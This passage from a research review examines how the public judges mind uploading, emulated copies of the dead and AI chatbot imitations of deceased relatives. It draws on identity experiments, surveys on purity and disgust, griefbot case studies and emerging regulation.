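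*The moral self and moral duties* partly avoids this ambiguity. Participants imagined that their partner and a stranger had exchanged brains, then said which patient was their real partner. If nothing else had changed, 76 per cent chose the patient with the partner's brain and 18 per cent chose neither. The share choosing neither rose to 32 per cent if the partner had lost his or her memories, and to 40 per cent if the partner had lost all moral conscience. People might therefore be more willing to accept a copy who had lost memories as the person who died than a copy who had lost all moral conscience.

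All of these duplicates had living bodies. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) asked directly about uploading in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*. They recruited 128 people, mostly through Prolific, and showed them clips of two uploaded characters from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. Most wanted to remain an original, but 28 per cent would also accept surviving as a copy. More of them considered uploaded life a new chapter than a direct continuation of the old self. In their ranking of worries, being "just a copy or clone" tied with hacking for third, behind mental abuse and a loss of meaning.

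Respondents' favourite reason for uploading was to be there for loved ones after death. That would work only if the loved ones accepted the copy, but the survey asked people only about uploading themselves. Respondents had also just watched clips of stories about copies, and there was no control group that hadn't seen them, so the 28 per cent figure is a weak guide to public opinion.

### Tomas's second copy

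If the company started a copy of Tomas now, while he is alive, most people would probably treat the copy as someone else, as 87 per cent of De Freitas and Rips's participants did when the original was present.

Tomas dies in March and the company starts the copy in April, so there is no living man with a competing claim to be Tomas. On the bodily account, Tomas is still dead, while on the psychological account he is talking to Ines. The experiments suggest that the public would disagree about whether the copy is Tomas, and that much would depend on how people first heard the story. Ines has more evidence than the public because she knows the copy remembers their first flat. After a month of evening conversations, he also shares memories with her that Tomas never had.

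In May the company starts a second copy from the same scan. He wakes up thinking it is still March and asks for Ines. The first copy is unchanged, but people may now judge him differently. In the nearest test, De Freitas and Rips told people that the scientists had brought the dead original back to life. About two thirds of those who had at first identified with the copy then stopped treating it as the only continuation. Of the same group, 23 per cent switched to the original, 41 per cent switched to both and 34 per cent stayed with the copy.

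The rival in that experiment was the original, who had the older claim. Tomas's second copy has no older claim, so fewer people would probably abandon the first copy for him. Yet by the usual tests his claim is strong, since he has the same memories up to the scan and may resemble the dead man more closely, having not spent a month as software. But the first copy already uses Tomas's name and spends his evenings with Ines. To accept the second copy as Tomas, she must either say that she has two husbands or stop treating the man she has been talking to since April as her husband.

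People may be more willing than one would expect to say that two copies are both the original person. In another story by De Freitas and Rips, two teletransported figures return to Derek's house as his wife is getting ready for bed. In one group, 62 per cent said that both were Derek, and in another, 57 per cent said that both could get into bed with her. The researchers take the drop as a sign that people retreat once they see what their answer implies. But the drop is only five points, and most people still said both, although a permissive answer is easy to give when the people involved are imaginary.

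Most likely, people would call the second copy a new person or a replica more often than they would the first. His existence might also damage the first copy's standing, because it shows that the company could start a third. Both predictions are inferences from how people treat rivals in general, since none of these experiments involved two copies started a month apart.

### The copy as impostor

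People don't accuse a recording of fraud, because an impostor has to be someone who presents himself as Tomas and is not. They are most likely to accuse a copy that they regard as a replica or a new person. They can do so even if they have a low opinion of the copy's mind. Ines's sister might say both that the thing feels nothing and that it is deceiving her. People already blame machines more readily than they protect them, and a copy who uses a dead man's name and asks for his wife would give them something to blame him for.

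Some of the evidence supports each half of this judgement separately. In the brain-exchange study, 18 per cent of participants rejected both patients as their real partner even when the partner's mind was intact. That comes close to calling someone an impostor, although the researchers did not ask whether anyone was lying. The share rose to 40 per cent when the partner had lost their conscience, which suggests that a family could stop recognising a copy as their relative if the scan was poor or an owner reprogrammed the copy's temper.

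*Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* reports that young children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as a blanket they sleep with, than for a favourite toy. They also often valued a possession of Queen Elizabeth II more than an exact copy. The preference for the original may be weaker when the duplicate is a person, because a copy of a dead person, unlike a blanket, could remind a relative of a promise she made in hospital.

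In most of this work, participants judged flesh-and-blood duplicates of strangers or of themselves. Critics cited in *Putting your money where your self is* suspect that answers to such bizarre stories partly reflect what people do to get through an experiment. Research on uploading has also tended to avoid the hardest case, in which there are two copies of one mind. In the story used in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, the researcher's body dies as he uploads because the experimenters did not want participants to think about that case. A better test would introduce participants to the emulation of a named dead man, vary his character and the number of copies, and ask both whether the emulation can suffer and whether it is deceiving the family. Some participants should be in mourning, since a widow's refusal to recognise the emulation as her husband would probably influence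 her neighbours more than any theory of identity.

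## Why many people find mind uploading wrong or disgusting

Some people would object to the copy of Tomas before asking whether he is Tomas, because they think it wrong to move a mind out of a body at all. In several studies, psychologists at the University of Helsinki found that this reaction is associated with attitudes to purity, sex and the afterlife. Other surveys have found anything from general opposition to mild enthusiasm. Nearly all of this research measures approval of the procedure, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would treat an uploaded person.

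### Purity, sexual disgust and science fiction

The Helsinki studies use versions of one short story, based on a thought experiment by Moravec. A scientist injects himself with microscopic machines that travel to his brain and replace his neurons one by one, copying each neuron's function to a computer. When the last neuron has been replaced, the machines shut down, his body drops to the floor and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rate statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the ratings.

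Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues gave the story to 952 people across four studies, published in 2018 as *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* They began without a hypothesis and tested many traits, three of which predicted people's judgements in every study that tested them. People tended to disapprove more if they cared more about moral purity, measured with items such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", or if they were more sensitive to sexual disgust, such as at overhearing two strangers having sex. People more familiar with science fiction tended to approve more.

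Each number in the table is the change in condemnation, in points on the seven-point scale, associated with a one-point rise in that trait after controlling for the other traits.

| Participants | Purity | Sexual disgust | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans, online | +0.25 | not reported | −0.10 |
| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | +0.27 | not measured | −0.24 |
| 221 visitors to the same library | +0.27 | +0.20 | −0.29 |
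| 303 Finnish students, online | +0.14 | +0.17 | −0.21 |

Two library visitors at opposite ends of the purity scale, but otherwise alike, would differ by about 1.6 points in their judgements, a large gap, though few people score at either end. The traits in the table explained only 9 per cent of the variation in judgements among the students, and even the fullest models explained only about a third in the library samples.

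Older people condemned the scientist more, by about 0.02 points per year of age in the first three samples, or one point between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers took moral attitudes and disgust into account. Finnish women condemned him more than Finnish men did, but that gap closed after adjustment for familiarity with science fiction. The studies can't show whether uploading will become respectable as people who grew up with such stories replace those who didn't, because people who already like the idea of uploading may be the ones who seek out the stories.

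Among the Americans, each additional point on the religiosity scale predicted 0.11 points more condemnation, even after adjustment for purity. In the first Finnish sample, the effect fell almost to zero once the researchers added moral attitudes to the model. Laakasuo and colleagues may be right to suggest that religion means different things in a very religious country and a very secular one. But with 160 participants, the Finnish estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the American one, so the two countries may not differ.

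### What the researchers ruled out

People who are easily disgusted by sex tend to disapprove of mind uploading. To test whether the story's revolting details, the needle and the machines in the blood, explained this pattern, the researchers had the scientist swallow a capsule in the later studies. The pattern stayed the same. Fear of infection and disgust at dirt did not predict condemnation either. Most participants were not much disgusted by uploading. When asked how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were, they gave an average answer below 3 out of 7. The finding is therefore weaker than headlines about disgust suggest.

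The scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain in different versions of the story, but the destination made no reliable difference to how readers judged him. Whether his heart stopped along with his brain made no reliable difference either, nor did a description of how he felt after the transfer. De Freitas and Rips found that a description of waking up as the copy made people much more willing to identify with it, so such descriptions may change who people think has survived without changing whether they approve. But each version of the scientist's story had only about 40 to 55 readers, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

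Broad personality traits also did not predict condemnation of mind uploading, and neither did skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Americans who liked careful reasoning tended to be more approving, but this link disappeared once the analysis accounted for concerns about purity.

It is unclear why people who are more easily disgusted by sex also tend to condemn uploading. Laakasuo and colleagues propose that people see the mind or soul as the essence of a person, and condemn uploading because it treats that essence as an object to be moved about. Some items on the sexual disgust scale also involve becoming an object for somebody else, such as learning that a person you dislike has fantasies about you. Nobody has tested this explanation. The link remained when the researchers controlled for political conservatism, which counts against the explanation that conservatives are both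 more easily disgusted by sex and more averse to change. In an interview for PsyPost (Dolan, 2021, *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*), Laakasuo admitted that his group had found the link repeatedly and could not make "heads or tails" of it.

### The calculating approver

The second Helsinki project started from a worry among AI safety researchers that the first person to upload might be ruthless and use superhuman abilities against everybody else. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) asked whether antisocial people find uploading more acceptable. They recruited 1,007 native English speakers on Prolific, gave them questionnaires on disgust and on "dark" personality traits, and had them judge twelve dilemmas in which killing or injuring one person would usually save several others. Then everyone read the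 story of the scientist.

Machiavellianism, the trait of people who agree with statements like "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way", predicted approval of mind uploading. It did so both directly and indirectly, because Machiavellian participants were more willing to sacrifice one person for the sake of several, and that willingness was also associated with approval. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that psychopathy would be associated with approval, but according to Neuroscience News' *Machiavellianism Predicts Approval of Mind Upload Technology*, it was connected with approval only through Machiavellianism.

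This does not show that manipulative people will upload first. Participants judged what a fictional scientist did to himself and were not asked to upload themselves. People who want to see a dying parent again may also have stronger motives than people who like manipulating others. The finding could still matter for stigma, because a belief that uploading attracts selfish people could become a stereotype of emulated people. This is an inference, and it assumes that the public would hear about the research or notice the same pattern.

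### The soul and the fear of death

In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, the Helsinki group examined the same 1,007 people's beliefs about death. The analysis was exploratory, with no preregistered predictions. On a seven-point scale, where higher scores mean greater approval of mind uploading, people who thought the soul or personality ends with the body averaged 4.58, those who were unsure averaged 4.21, and those who believed in an afterlife averaged 3.91. Even the believers were close to the midpoint, and the sample as a whole leaned slightly towards approval. About two thirds of the sample was atheist or agnostic, which probably raised the average.

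People who felt more strongly that their lives mattered also approved less of mind uploading. The researchers measured this feeling with items such as "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters". Each point on the scale went with about 0.18 points less approval, and the effect was somewhat steeper among people unsure about the afterlife. Having goals or finding life comprehensible made no separate difference. The correlation between mattering and approval was −0.19, so mattering accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in approval.

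People who believe in an afterlife may have no use for uploading, but that does not explain why they would condemn it. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* points out that people with good eyesight do not condemn those who wear glasses. Believers may think that life and death are for God to decide, so people should not extend their own lives by machine, or they may see a technological afterlife as a rival to the religious one. People who feel that they matter may expect to live on through a legacy and find uploading pointless, or they may regard the body as sacred, which would connect this finding with the earlier one about purity. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure any of them.

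People who fear death more should be more approving of mind uploading, and in the second library sample they were, though only weakly. A one-point increase in death anxiety was associated with an increase in approval of about 0.15. This fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant once the model included sexual disgust.

The evidence on suicide is harder to interpret. Laakasuo and colleagues report that people who condemn suicide were more approving of uploading, and conclude that the public sees uploading as a way of prolonging life. But they also say that high scores on the suicide scale meant acceptance of suicide, with items such as "People should have the right to take their own lives". If that description is correct, they have the result backwards, and people who accept suicide were more approving of uploading. That would make sense if some participants thought the scientist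 had killed himself. It also fits better with the 2023 paper, which raises suicide as a possible reason for religious disapproval. In either case, the link faded once the researchers controlled for moral attitudes, so it is weak evidence.

### General opposition, rising favour and frozen brains

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports general opposition to mind uploading, based on two questions in the 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey. One question asked people whether they supported humans using advanced technology to upload their minds. The other asked them to place themselves between arguments for and against uploading. The arguments in favor were that uploaded humans might use fewer resources, live free of disease and be better able to improve the world. The arguments against were that uploading might mean "that we are no longer truly human" and might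 distract people from the real world.

Angela Thornton, at the University of Nottingham, and her colleagues found a warmer response. They report that people have become significantly more favourable to uploading over a few years, although awareness of it has hardly changed, and that more of them would upload if their body were dying. The latest data come from the 128 people who visited Thornton's storytelling website between February 2023 and February 2024. These visitors leaned slightly towards uploading even before they met the uploaded characters, and just under a third already claimed to know a lot about the idea. With samples this small, the rise may partly reflect who volunteered.

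Just over half of Thornton's participants wanted a physical body in their new life, and few wanted to live as an avatar in a virtual world. The idea of a robot body put many of them off. Participants also worried that such technology would widen the gap between privileged and disadvantaged people. This objection doesn't depend on concerns about purity, so someone who holds it may accept the procedure itself and still resent the people who can afford it.

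Cryopreservation, the freezing of people after death, is the closest thing to uploading that a person can buy. Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021) surveyed 1,478 American internet users for *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation*. Forty-eight per cent agreed that it was an exciting idea that they meant to look into, and 15 per cent disagreed. Only 4 per cent thought it should be illegal. Six per cent said they intended to be frozen, but four fifths of those had done nothing about it, and only about 3,100 living people worldwide had made the arrangements. People who believed in an afterlife were slightly more likely to support a ban, in line with the Helsinki results. A wish to see the future made a difference to people's interest, but fear of death did not.

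These surveys asked people to judge different things, and a person's opinions about strangers, society and themselves need not agree. The scientist in the Helsinki story acts alone and on his own brain, so a tolerant person might not object to what he does but still oppose a society in which everybody uploads. Thornton asked participants about their own choices, including what they would do if their body were dying.

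The setting probably mattered as well. Respondents to the AIMS supplement also answered questions about the dangers of AI, including human extinction, and they strongly supported bans on AI-enhanced humans and on sentient AI. Thornton's participants spent an average of 71 minutes with two sympathetic characters. Gillett and colleagues recruited through Craigslist, with an advertisement that mentioned "brain freezing" and offered the chance of a gift card. Their introduction described cryopreservation as a practice of emergency medicine, and all three researchers are affiliated with a foundation that promotes cryopreservation. Of these samples, only the AIMS one resembles the American population, so it is the best guide to what Americans thought in 2023. The Helsinki studies are more useful for explaining who objects than for estimating how many people do.

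In the cryopreservation survey, 4 per cent of respondents wanted a ban, but 14 per cent believed that "most people" did. Only 5 per cent gave social stigma as a reason for not having signed up, but 31 per cent listed it among the biggest problems with cryopreservation. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where people misjudge what others privately think and behave accordingly. If the same happened with emulated people, a manager with no objection to the emulated bookkeeper might still keep her away from clients because he imagined that they would mind. Exclusion could then be more common than dislike. The survey does not show that anyone acts in this way, and its self-selected respondents may have been unusually accepting of cryopreservation.

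### From the procedure to the person

Stigma would have to attach to whoever results from the procedure and lower his status, so disapproval of the scientist is not enough. A reader could think that the scientist did something wrong and hold nothing against the man in the computer. The 2023 AIMS surveys suggest that people make this distinction, since Americans generally opposed uploading but ranked exact digital copies of human brains first among eleven artificial beings for moral concern. The comparison is loose because the list included no human beings and the question did not say how the copies were made.

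The history of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, shows how much judgements of a technology can differ from judgements of the people it creates. In 1971 the bioethicist Leon Kass argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that IVF would be an unethical experiment on the unborn. He later chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, and Laakasuo and colleagues cite him as a public figure who condemned technologies like uploading by openly appealing to disgust. When Louise Brown, the first person conceived by IVF, was born in England in 1978, her parents received hate mail. In her memoir she describes a parcel containing a broken test tube and a plastic foetus. More than ten million people have since been born through IVF, and they do not form an underclass in any country.

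One reason is that the public soon came to accept IVF itself. Gallup found 60 per cent of Americans in favour in 1978, and 82 per cent considered it morally acceptable in 2024. A stricter test is how people who still condemn IVF regard those born through it. The Catholic Church has opposed IVF for decades, but the Vatican's 1987 instruction *Donum Vitae* also teaches that every child born through it must be "accepted as a living gift of the divine Goodness". This official doctrine doesn't show how parishioners behaved, but it does show that a person or an institution can readily condemn the procedure while accepting the people born through it.

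Susan Golombok and colleagues followed families in Britain, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, and reported in 2002 that about a hundred IVF children approaching adolescence were as well adjusted as adopted and naturally conceived children. They measured the children's well-being, not other people's attitudes. Many of the parents had not told the child how he or she was conceived, and classmates could not have guessed. In Goffman's terms, IVF conception was an attribute that people could hide.

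Unlike IVF babies, children born outside marriage suffered for the way they were conceived. English common law treated such a child as *filius nullius*, the child of nobody, with no right to inherit, and most of that disadvantage lasted well into the twentieth century. These children were as innocent as IVF babies and looked like everyone else, so innocence and an ordinary appearance are not enough to protect a person from condemnation of the act that produced them. But birth certificates revealed these children's status, and in 1947 Britain introduced a short certificate that left out the parents' names, partly to spare the children embarrassment. Other heirs also gained when the law excluded these children. The parents' offence was also sexual. If disapproval based on purity spreads to offspring more easily than disapproval based on risk, the Helsinki findings suggest that emulated people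 may be stigmatized too, though this is speculation from a single comparison.

Emulated people have some of the disadvantages of both groups, and they may also be blamed for the procedure that created them. A rule could require the emulated bookkeeper to carry a mark beside her name, as the old certificates marked the child, and rivals for her job would benefit from her exclusion. Unlike an IVF child, she doesn't have a newborn's face to win people's sympathy. People who disapprove of uploading could also hurt Tomas's copy whether or not they accept that he is Tomas. If they do, they can blame him for choosing the act they condemn, since Tomas presumably signed a form before the company scanned him. If they think he is a new person, he is blameless, but he has lost his claim to Tomas's wife and pension.

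Approval of the procedure does little to protect the uploaded scientist either. Machiavellian participants tended to judge his decision more favourably, but they were also more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save a larger number. An employer might welcome uploading because it supplies skilled workers whom he can pause at night, and a customer might welcome it because the work is cheap. The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues on robots in dangerous jobs suggests that both might also become less willing to see a mind in the worker. Nobody has yet asked the same participants to judge both the scientist's decision and how he should be treated afterwards.

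## How the public has received AI imitations of the dead

A chatbot that imitates a dead relative can cost as little as 30 dollars. A widow who buys one faces some of the same problems that Tomas's wife, Ines, would face with his copy. She has to decide whether her husband would have wanted this, and live with what her neighbours think of her for using it.

### How people make an imitation

The simplest imitations are archives that a relative can question. With the app HereAfter AI, a person records stories while alive, and relatives later ask for them in conversation. *AI and the Afterlife* (Mladin, 2024), a report for the Christian think tank Theos, quotes the app's founder, James Vlahos, who worries that invented answers could be "a horrible and deceptive experience" for relatives.

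Generative imitations produce new sentences. Their makers start with a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. They give it a description of the dead person and samples of his messages, and it continues the conversation in his style. Some makers also train the model on those messages, which makes it more likely to use his favourite phrases. For speech, a second program imitates his voice from recordings, and for video, another moves the face in a photograph to match the sound. Index on Censorship (2025) reports that the South Korean company DeepBrain AI claims to need only one photo and ten seconds of speech.

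Customers often decide what the imitation of a dead person is like. In *Should AI be allowed to resurrect the dead?*, Muldoon describes a young Chinese woman he calls Roro, who made a public chatbot of her late mother on the platform Xingye. She wrote out the main events of her mother's life, defined how the character should behave and kept adjusting its replies. The chatbot was gentler and more attentive than her mother, who had often been critical, and Roro found making it healing.

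*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people who used AI imitations of the dead. Users chose what to tell the software, corrected it and filled the gaps from imagination, so the figure they talked to became idealised. Some later had trouble telling their own memories from ones the software had made up. One woman showed a photograph to a chatbot imitating her grandmother, and it replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the software had invented it. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) retells her case and reports that the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion".

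The chatbot grandmother, like the model trained on a diary, had no memory of the day. Roro could also soften her mother's character without altering anyone's mind, whereas the same edit to an emulated person would change that person.

### Who would use one

Most people surveyed don't want an AI imitation of a loved one. Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one* reports an Ontario survey in which 76 per cent of respondents would not want their partner turned into a chatbot, and only 6 per cent wanted to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one. The estate-planning company Willful ran the survey, and the article gives no sample size. *Grief in the Age of AI*, from the bereavement company Empathy, reports a survey of more than 6,000 bereaved adults. Only 23 per cent were comfortable with AI recreating a loved one's voice, while 56 per cent were comfortable with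 it handling practical tasks such as paperwork.

An article in the Croatian newspaper 24sata, *'Umjetna inteligencija oživjela mi je majku, i dalje pričamo...'* ("Artificial intelligence brought my mother back to life, and we still talk"), reports that 6 per cent of bereaved people have used an imitation and that 97 per cent of those reported at least one benefit. The 97 per cent appears to come from Empathy's survey, where it covers everyone who used AI during bereavement, including people who only wanted practical guidance, so it doesn't measure how people feel about imitations.

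*How Far is Digital Recreation of the Deceased Acceptable?*, a Japanese conference paper, reports an online survey of 1,000 people in February 2025. Between 30 and 40 per cent were receptive to AI-generated images and videos of the dead, and fewer were receptive to chatting with them. In earlier Japanese studies, from 2021 to 2023, only 1.3 to 6.6 per cent were willing to interact with a recreated dead person. The researchers see signs of a shift in attitudes. They may be right, but the 2025 questions were about historical figures, people of the early twentieth century and the respondents' own ancestors, and watching a video of a distant ancestor is a much smaller step than talking to a recreation of a parent who died recently.

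Respondents in Japan who had recently lost someone were more accepting than the rest. People who try an imitation also tend to react more warmly. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) reports a study in which 16 bereaved people compared imitations that spoke as the dead person with imitations that spoke about that person. Participants mostly preferred the first kind, and one woman who had lost her mother said she had got the closure she needed. The University of Colorado Boulder quotes a researcher who had expected otherwise: "I ended up being completely wrong. People thought it was amazing."

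The surveys and the user studies don't necessarily conflict. Someone who finds the idea repulsive won't volunteer to chat with an imitation of a dead parent, so user studies leave out most of the people who object. A short trial can also miss regrets that come later. Rebecca Nolan, who lost her father at 14, used to talk to him in her head. She told CTV News that after she trained a bot to clone his voice, it felt as if he had moved out of her and into a computer. She now wishes she had never made the bot.

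### What people object to

Consent has by far the largest measured effect on public acceptance. In an American survey experiment, 58 per cent of respondents found digital resurrection socially acceptable if the dead person had agreed to it, but only 3 per cent did if the person had refused. Fifty-nine per cent opposed their own digital resurrection.

Public acceptance also depends on what the imitation is used for. *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave*, by Yonathan Arbel and Lopez, reports from a nationwide American survey that the public broadly supports memorials and educational uses under the family's control. Most respondents rejected commercial and political uses, even when relatives were behind them.

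Surveys with fixed answers reveal little about why people hold these views. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, interviewed 25 people in the Chinese province of Guangdong in October 2024. AI imitations of the dead are an established business in China. According to one report they cite, customers placed more than 600 orders in one year, at prices from several thousand to tens of thousands of yuan. Nearly all the interviewees had lost someone, but the researchers had not selected them for having used these services, so their answers are mostly about something they imagined.

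One participant thought he would find an inaccurate imitation ridiculous, because it would remind him that it was not really his relative. Another called a resurrected relative "just a collection of data". A lawyer wondered whether making an AI of his grandfather would erase the grandfather's real existence, and others worried about dependence, fraud against poorly educated families and misuse of private data. Few rejected the technology outright. Many wanted only close family to have access, and one suggested that people should gradually stop using it.

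Interviewees also expected other people to look down on users. A teacher described a bereaved parent who says, "I'm going home to be with my child", and thought others might find this bizarre or crazy. Lu and colleagues suspect that the embarrassment comes less from AI than from grief that is too long or too visible. People might judge Ines the same way if she spent every evening talking to Tomas's copy. Users interviewed by Li and Lan valued imitations partly because they could grieve in private, without social pressure.

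More than 85 per cent of psychiatrists and more than 90 per cent of counsellors surveyed thought that AI imitations of the dead would probably disrupt healthy grieving, according to 24sata. The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) reports that over 2,000 psychiatrists answered the first survey, and the American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) puts the number of counsellors at more than 770. These are predictions by people who mostly see grief when it has gone wrong. No study has yet followed users for years and compared them with similar mourners who did not use the imitations.

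Rolling Stone's *KI-Chatbots halten Verstorbene am Leben. Aber sollten sie das?* ("AI chatbots keep the dead alive. But should they?") describes Anthony, an American laboratory technician who paid 30 dollars for a chatbot of his dead cousin. His family disliked the idea at first but became more open to it. Anthony says it is fine as long as he knows that the chatbot isn't his cousin and that he is only talking to a character. That disclaimer makes his habit respectable, but Ines could not use it without denying that the copy is Tomas.

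### Whom people blamed in public cases

In November 2021, another driver shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage dispute in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, the court watched a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey forgave his killer. Pelkey's sister had written the words and made the video with her husband, although she said she was not ready to forgive the man herself. Worth reports that the judge praised the video and sentenced the man to 10.5 years for manslaughter, a year more than the state had asked for. Critics worried about the court, and there was much less anger at the family. The defence lawyer expected an appeal to examine whether the judge had relied on the video improperly.

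Three months later, the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an avatar of Joaquin Oliver, a 17-year-old killed in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Oliver's parents had made the avatar to campaign for gun control. Critics directed most of their anger at Acosta, and some viewers asked why he hadn't interviewed a living survivor. Oliver's father replied that people who objected to the AI were focusing on the wrong problem. Arbel and Lopez's respondents disliked political uses of such avatars even when relatives were responsible, so viewers may simply have been reluctant to attack grieving parents in public.

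In November 2025, Calum Worthy, a former Disney Channel actor, advertised his app 2wai with a film in which a pregnant woman asks an avatar of her dead mother for advice. The avatar later talks to the grandson as he grows up. Many people who replied called the product demonic or compared it with "Be Right Back", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* about a woman who buys an imitation of her dead boyfriend. The family in the film was fictional, so the outrage could only be about the product and the people selling it.

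OpenAI's video app Sora, which appeared in the autumn of 2025, required permission to use a living person's likeness but allowed historical figures. Users soon made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI stopped these at the request of King's estate and let representatives of recently deceased public figures opt out. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. In China, strangers posted recreations of the singer Qiao Renliang, who had died in 2016, in March 2024. His father said that nobody had asked the family and that the videos reopened a wound. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) cites an investigation by Red Star News into the trade behind such recreations.

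In these cases people blamed a court, a journalist, a company or strangers on the internet. They rarely blamed the imitation, presumably because they didn't think it was a person. People could also blame an emulated person, especially if she had agreed to appear in the courtroom or the advertisement.

### Harms, safeguards and a defence

In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge illustrate the dangers with three invented companies. In one story, a woman uses a free imitation of her grandmother, which begins recommending a food delivery service in her grandmother's voice. In another, a dying mother leaves an imitation of herself for her eight-year-old son, and it starts to talk as if they will meet again soon. In the third, an old man secretly buys his two adult children a twenty-year subscription to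 an imitation of himself. One wants nothing to do with it, and the other grows exhausted but cannot shut it down because the contract was with their father.

The two researchers distinguish between the person whose data is used, the person who inherits control of the data, and the person who talks to the imitation, since each may want something different. They recommend that both the dead person and the user consent, that children not have access, and that companies disclose what the user is talking to and provide a dignified way to retire it, perhaps with a digital funeral. An emulated father on a twenty-year contract would have his own interest in how the contract ended, and retiring him, even with a funeral, would mean killing him.

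Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker are more hopeful. *Generative Ghosts* (2024) uses that term for AI agents that represent a dead person, can produce new material and might act on their own. Morris and Brubaker think much of the danger depends on how a ghost is designed. It can speak as the dead person or as a narrator who knows about him, and it can stay fixed at the date of death or keep learning. The person may set it up himself, or others may do it after he dies. They see benefits for mourners and for people who want to leave something behind, but also risks to mental health, reputation and security, such as criminals hijacking a ghost. Participants in the Colorado study preferred first-person imitations, which makes cautious design harder because those are also the most likely to make users forget they are talking to an AI.

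The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler defend AI imitations of the dead in *Communing with the Dead Online* (2022). They draw on the theory of continuing bonds, which holds that healthy mourners often change their relationship with the dead instead of ending it. People already talk to the dead at gravesides and keep their old voicemails. A chatbot that lets a widow resume a familiar habit of conversation with her husband might steady her without convincing her that he is back.

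Mladin replies that a chatbot blurs the difference between the dead person and the means of remembering him, which a lock of hair never did. Users know they have bought a chatbot but may still feel that someone has heard and understood them. The scarf story supports Mladin, though it comes from a user who noticed the problem and asked about it. Evidence on whether long-term users come to hold false beliefs could partly settle the disagreement, but small interview studies cannot supply it.

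Other critics worry more about the dead than about mourners. Neuroscience News' *AI Rebirth* reports that Tom Divon and Christian Pentzold examined over 50 cases and described the dead as performing "spectral labor", because others use their voices and faces for emotional, political or commercial ends without their consent. BFHU's *Artificially Alive* gives the example of the American activist Charlie Kirk, whose likeness can keep addressing new audiences after his death without his being able to refuse. "Labor" is a metaphor here because no one is working, but it would be literal if a company used emulated people in the same way.

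### Rules made for imitations

Many of the rules protect people who were famous or had a commercial identity. *A Right to Be Left Dead* describes a 2020 New York law that gives performers a property right in realistic computer-generated performances they never gave. A 2022 Louisiana law lets people block unauthorised commercial use of their identity, including digital replicas, for fifty years after death. Arbel and Lopez complain that laws built around celebrities neglect ordinary people, who leave plenty of data but cannot afford elaborate wills. They want courts to presume that a family may make a memorial or educational imitation, and that any other imitation needs the dead person's explicit consent.

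Chinese law also relies heavily on relatives. Article 49 of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which *The politics of postmortem privacy* (2026) cites, lets close relatives see, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless the person arranged otherwise. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, has since focused on mourners in its proposed rules on human-like AI services. Muldoon names Xingye, the platform that hosts the imitation of Roro's mother, as one of the reasons for the proposal. The draft would have stopped providers from simulating the relatives of elderly users. The South China Morning Post reported that rules on such services took effect in July 2026.

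*Multi-stakeholder perspectives on governing innovation in the digital afterlife* reports 69 interviews in which most interviewees wanted some form of governance but did not agree on which.

### What would carry over to emulated people

Disputes over consent would carry over to emulated people, with harsher consequences. The usual remedy for an unauthorised imitation is to delete it. Suppose a hospital scanned Tomas against his written wishes and a company started the copy. If opinion followed the consent experiment, almost everybody would think that the copy should not exist. Yet the copy would have done nothing wrong, and deleting him to honour Tomas's refusal would kill him. A takedown law written for chatbots might require his deletion if a court classed him as a replica. This is an inference from reactions to products without minds, and some people who favour deleting a chatbot would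 surely hesitate to delete a copy who begged them not to.

Relatives might also expect to keep speaking for the dead. The law and public opinion tend to give families this role, which is sensible when the dead cannot speak. Pelkey's sister knew him well and may have guessed correctly what he would have said, but an emulated Pelkey could have asked for the maximum sentence or refused to attend. A family that had spent a year with a gentle, editable imitation might be disappointed by an emulated relative who could bring up old quarrels and refuse to be corrected.

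The greatest difference between an emulated person and an imitation is that the emulated person can object on his own behalf, but this may protect him less than one would expect. A language model can also plead not to be switched off, especially if told to play a frightened man. Listeners who have heard such pleas from chatbots would need a reason to take his more seriously. He could offer the records of how his scan was made, or unrecorded memories that someone could check, such as where he hid the spare key. A company that wanted to keep him quiet could call his objections a malfunction.

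Familiarity with imitations might therefore teach people to dismiss emulated people before any exist, though nobody has tested this. People who use an imitation sensibly get constant practice in discounting what it says. Anthony keeps in mind that the imitation of his cousin is a character, and Lu and colleagues' interviewees already use the phrase "a collection of data". The AIMS survey's finding of low moral concern for virtual avatars is consistent with this conjecture. So is the finding that Prolific's volunteers, who had far more experience of talking with AI than the general public, cared less about it. Neither result shows that experience caused the lack of concern.

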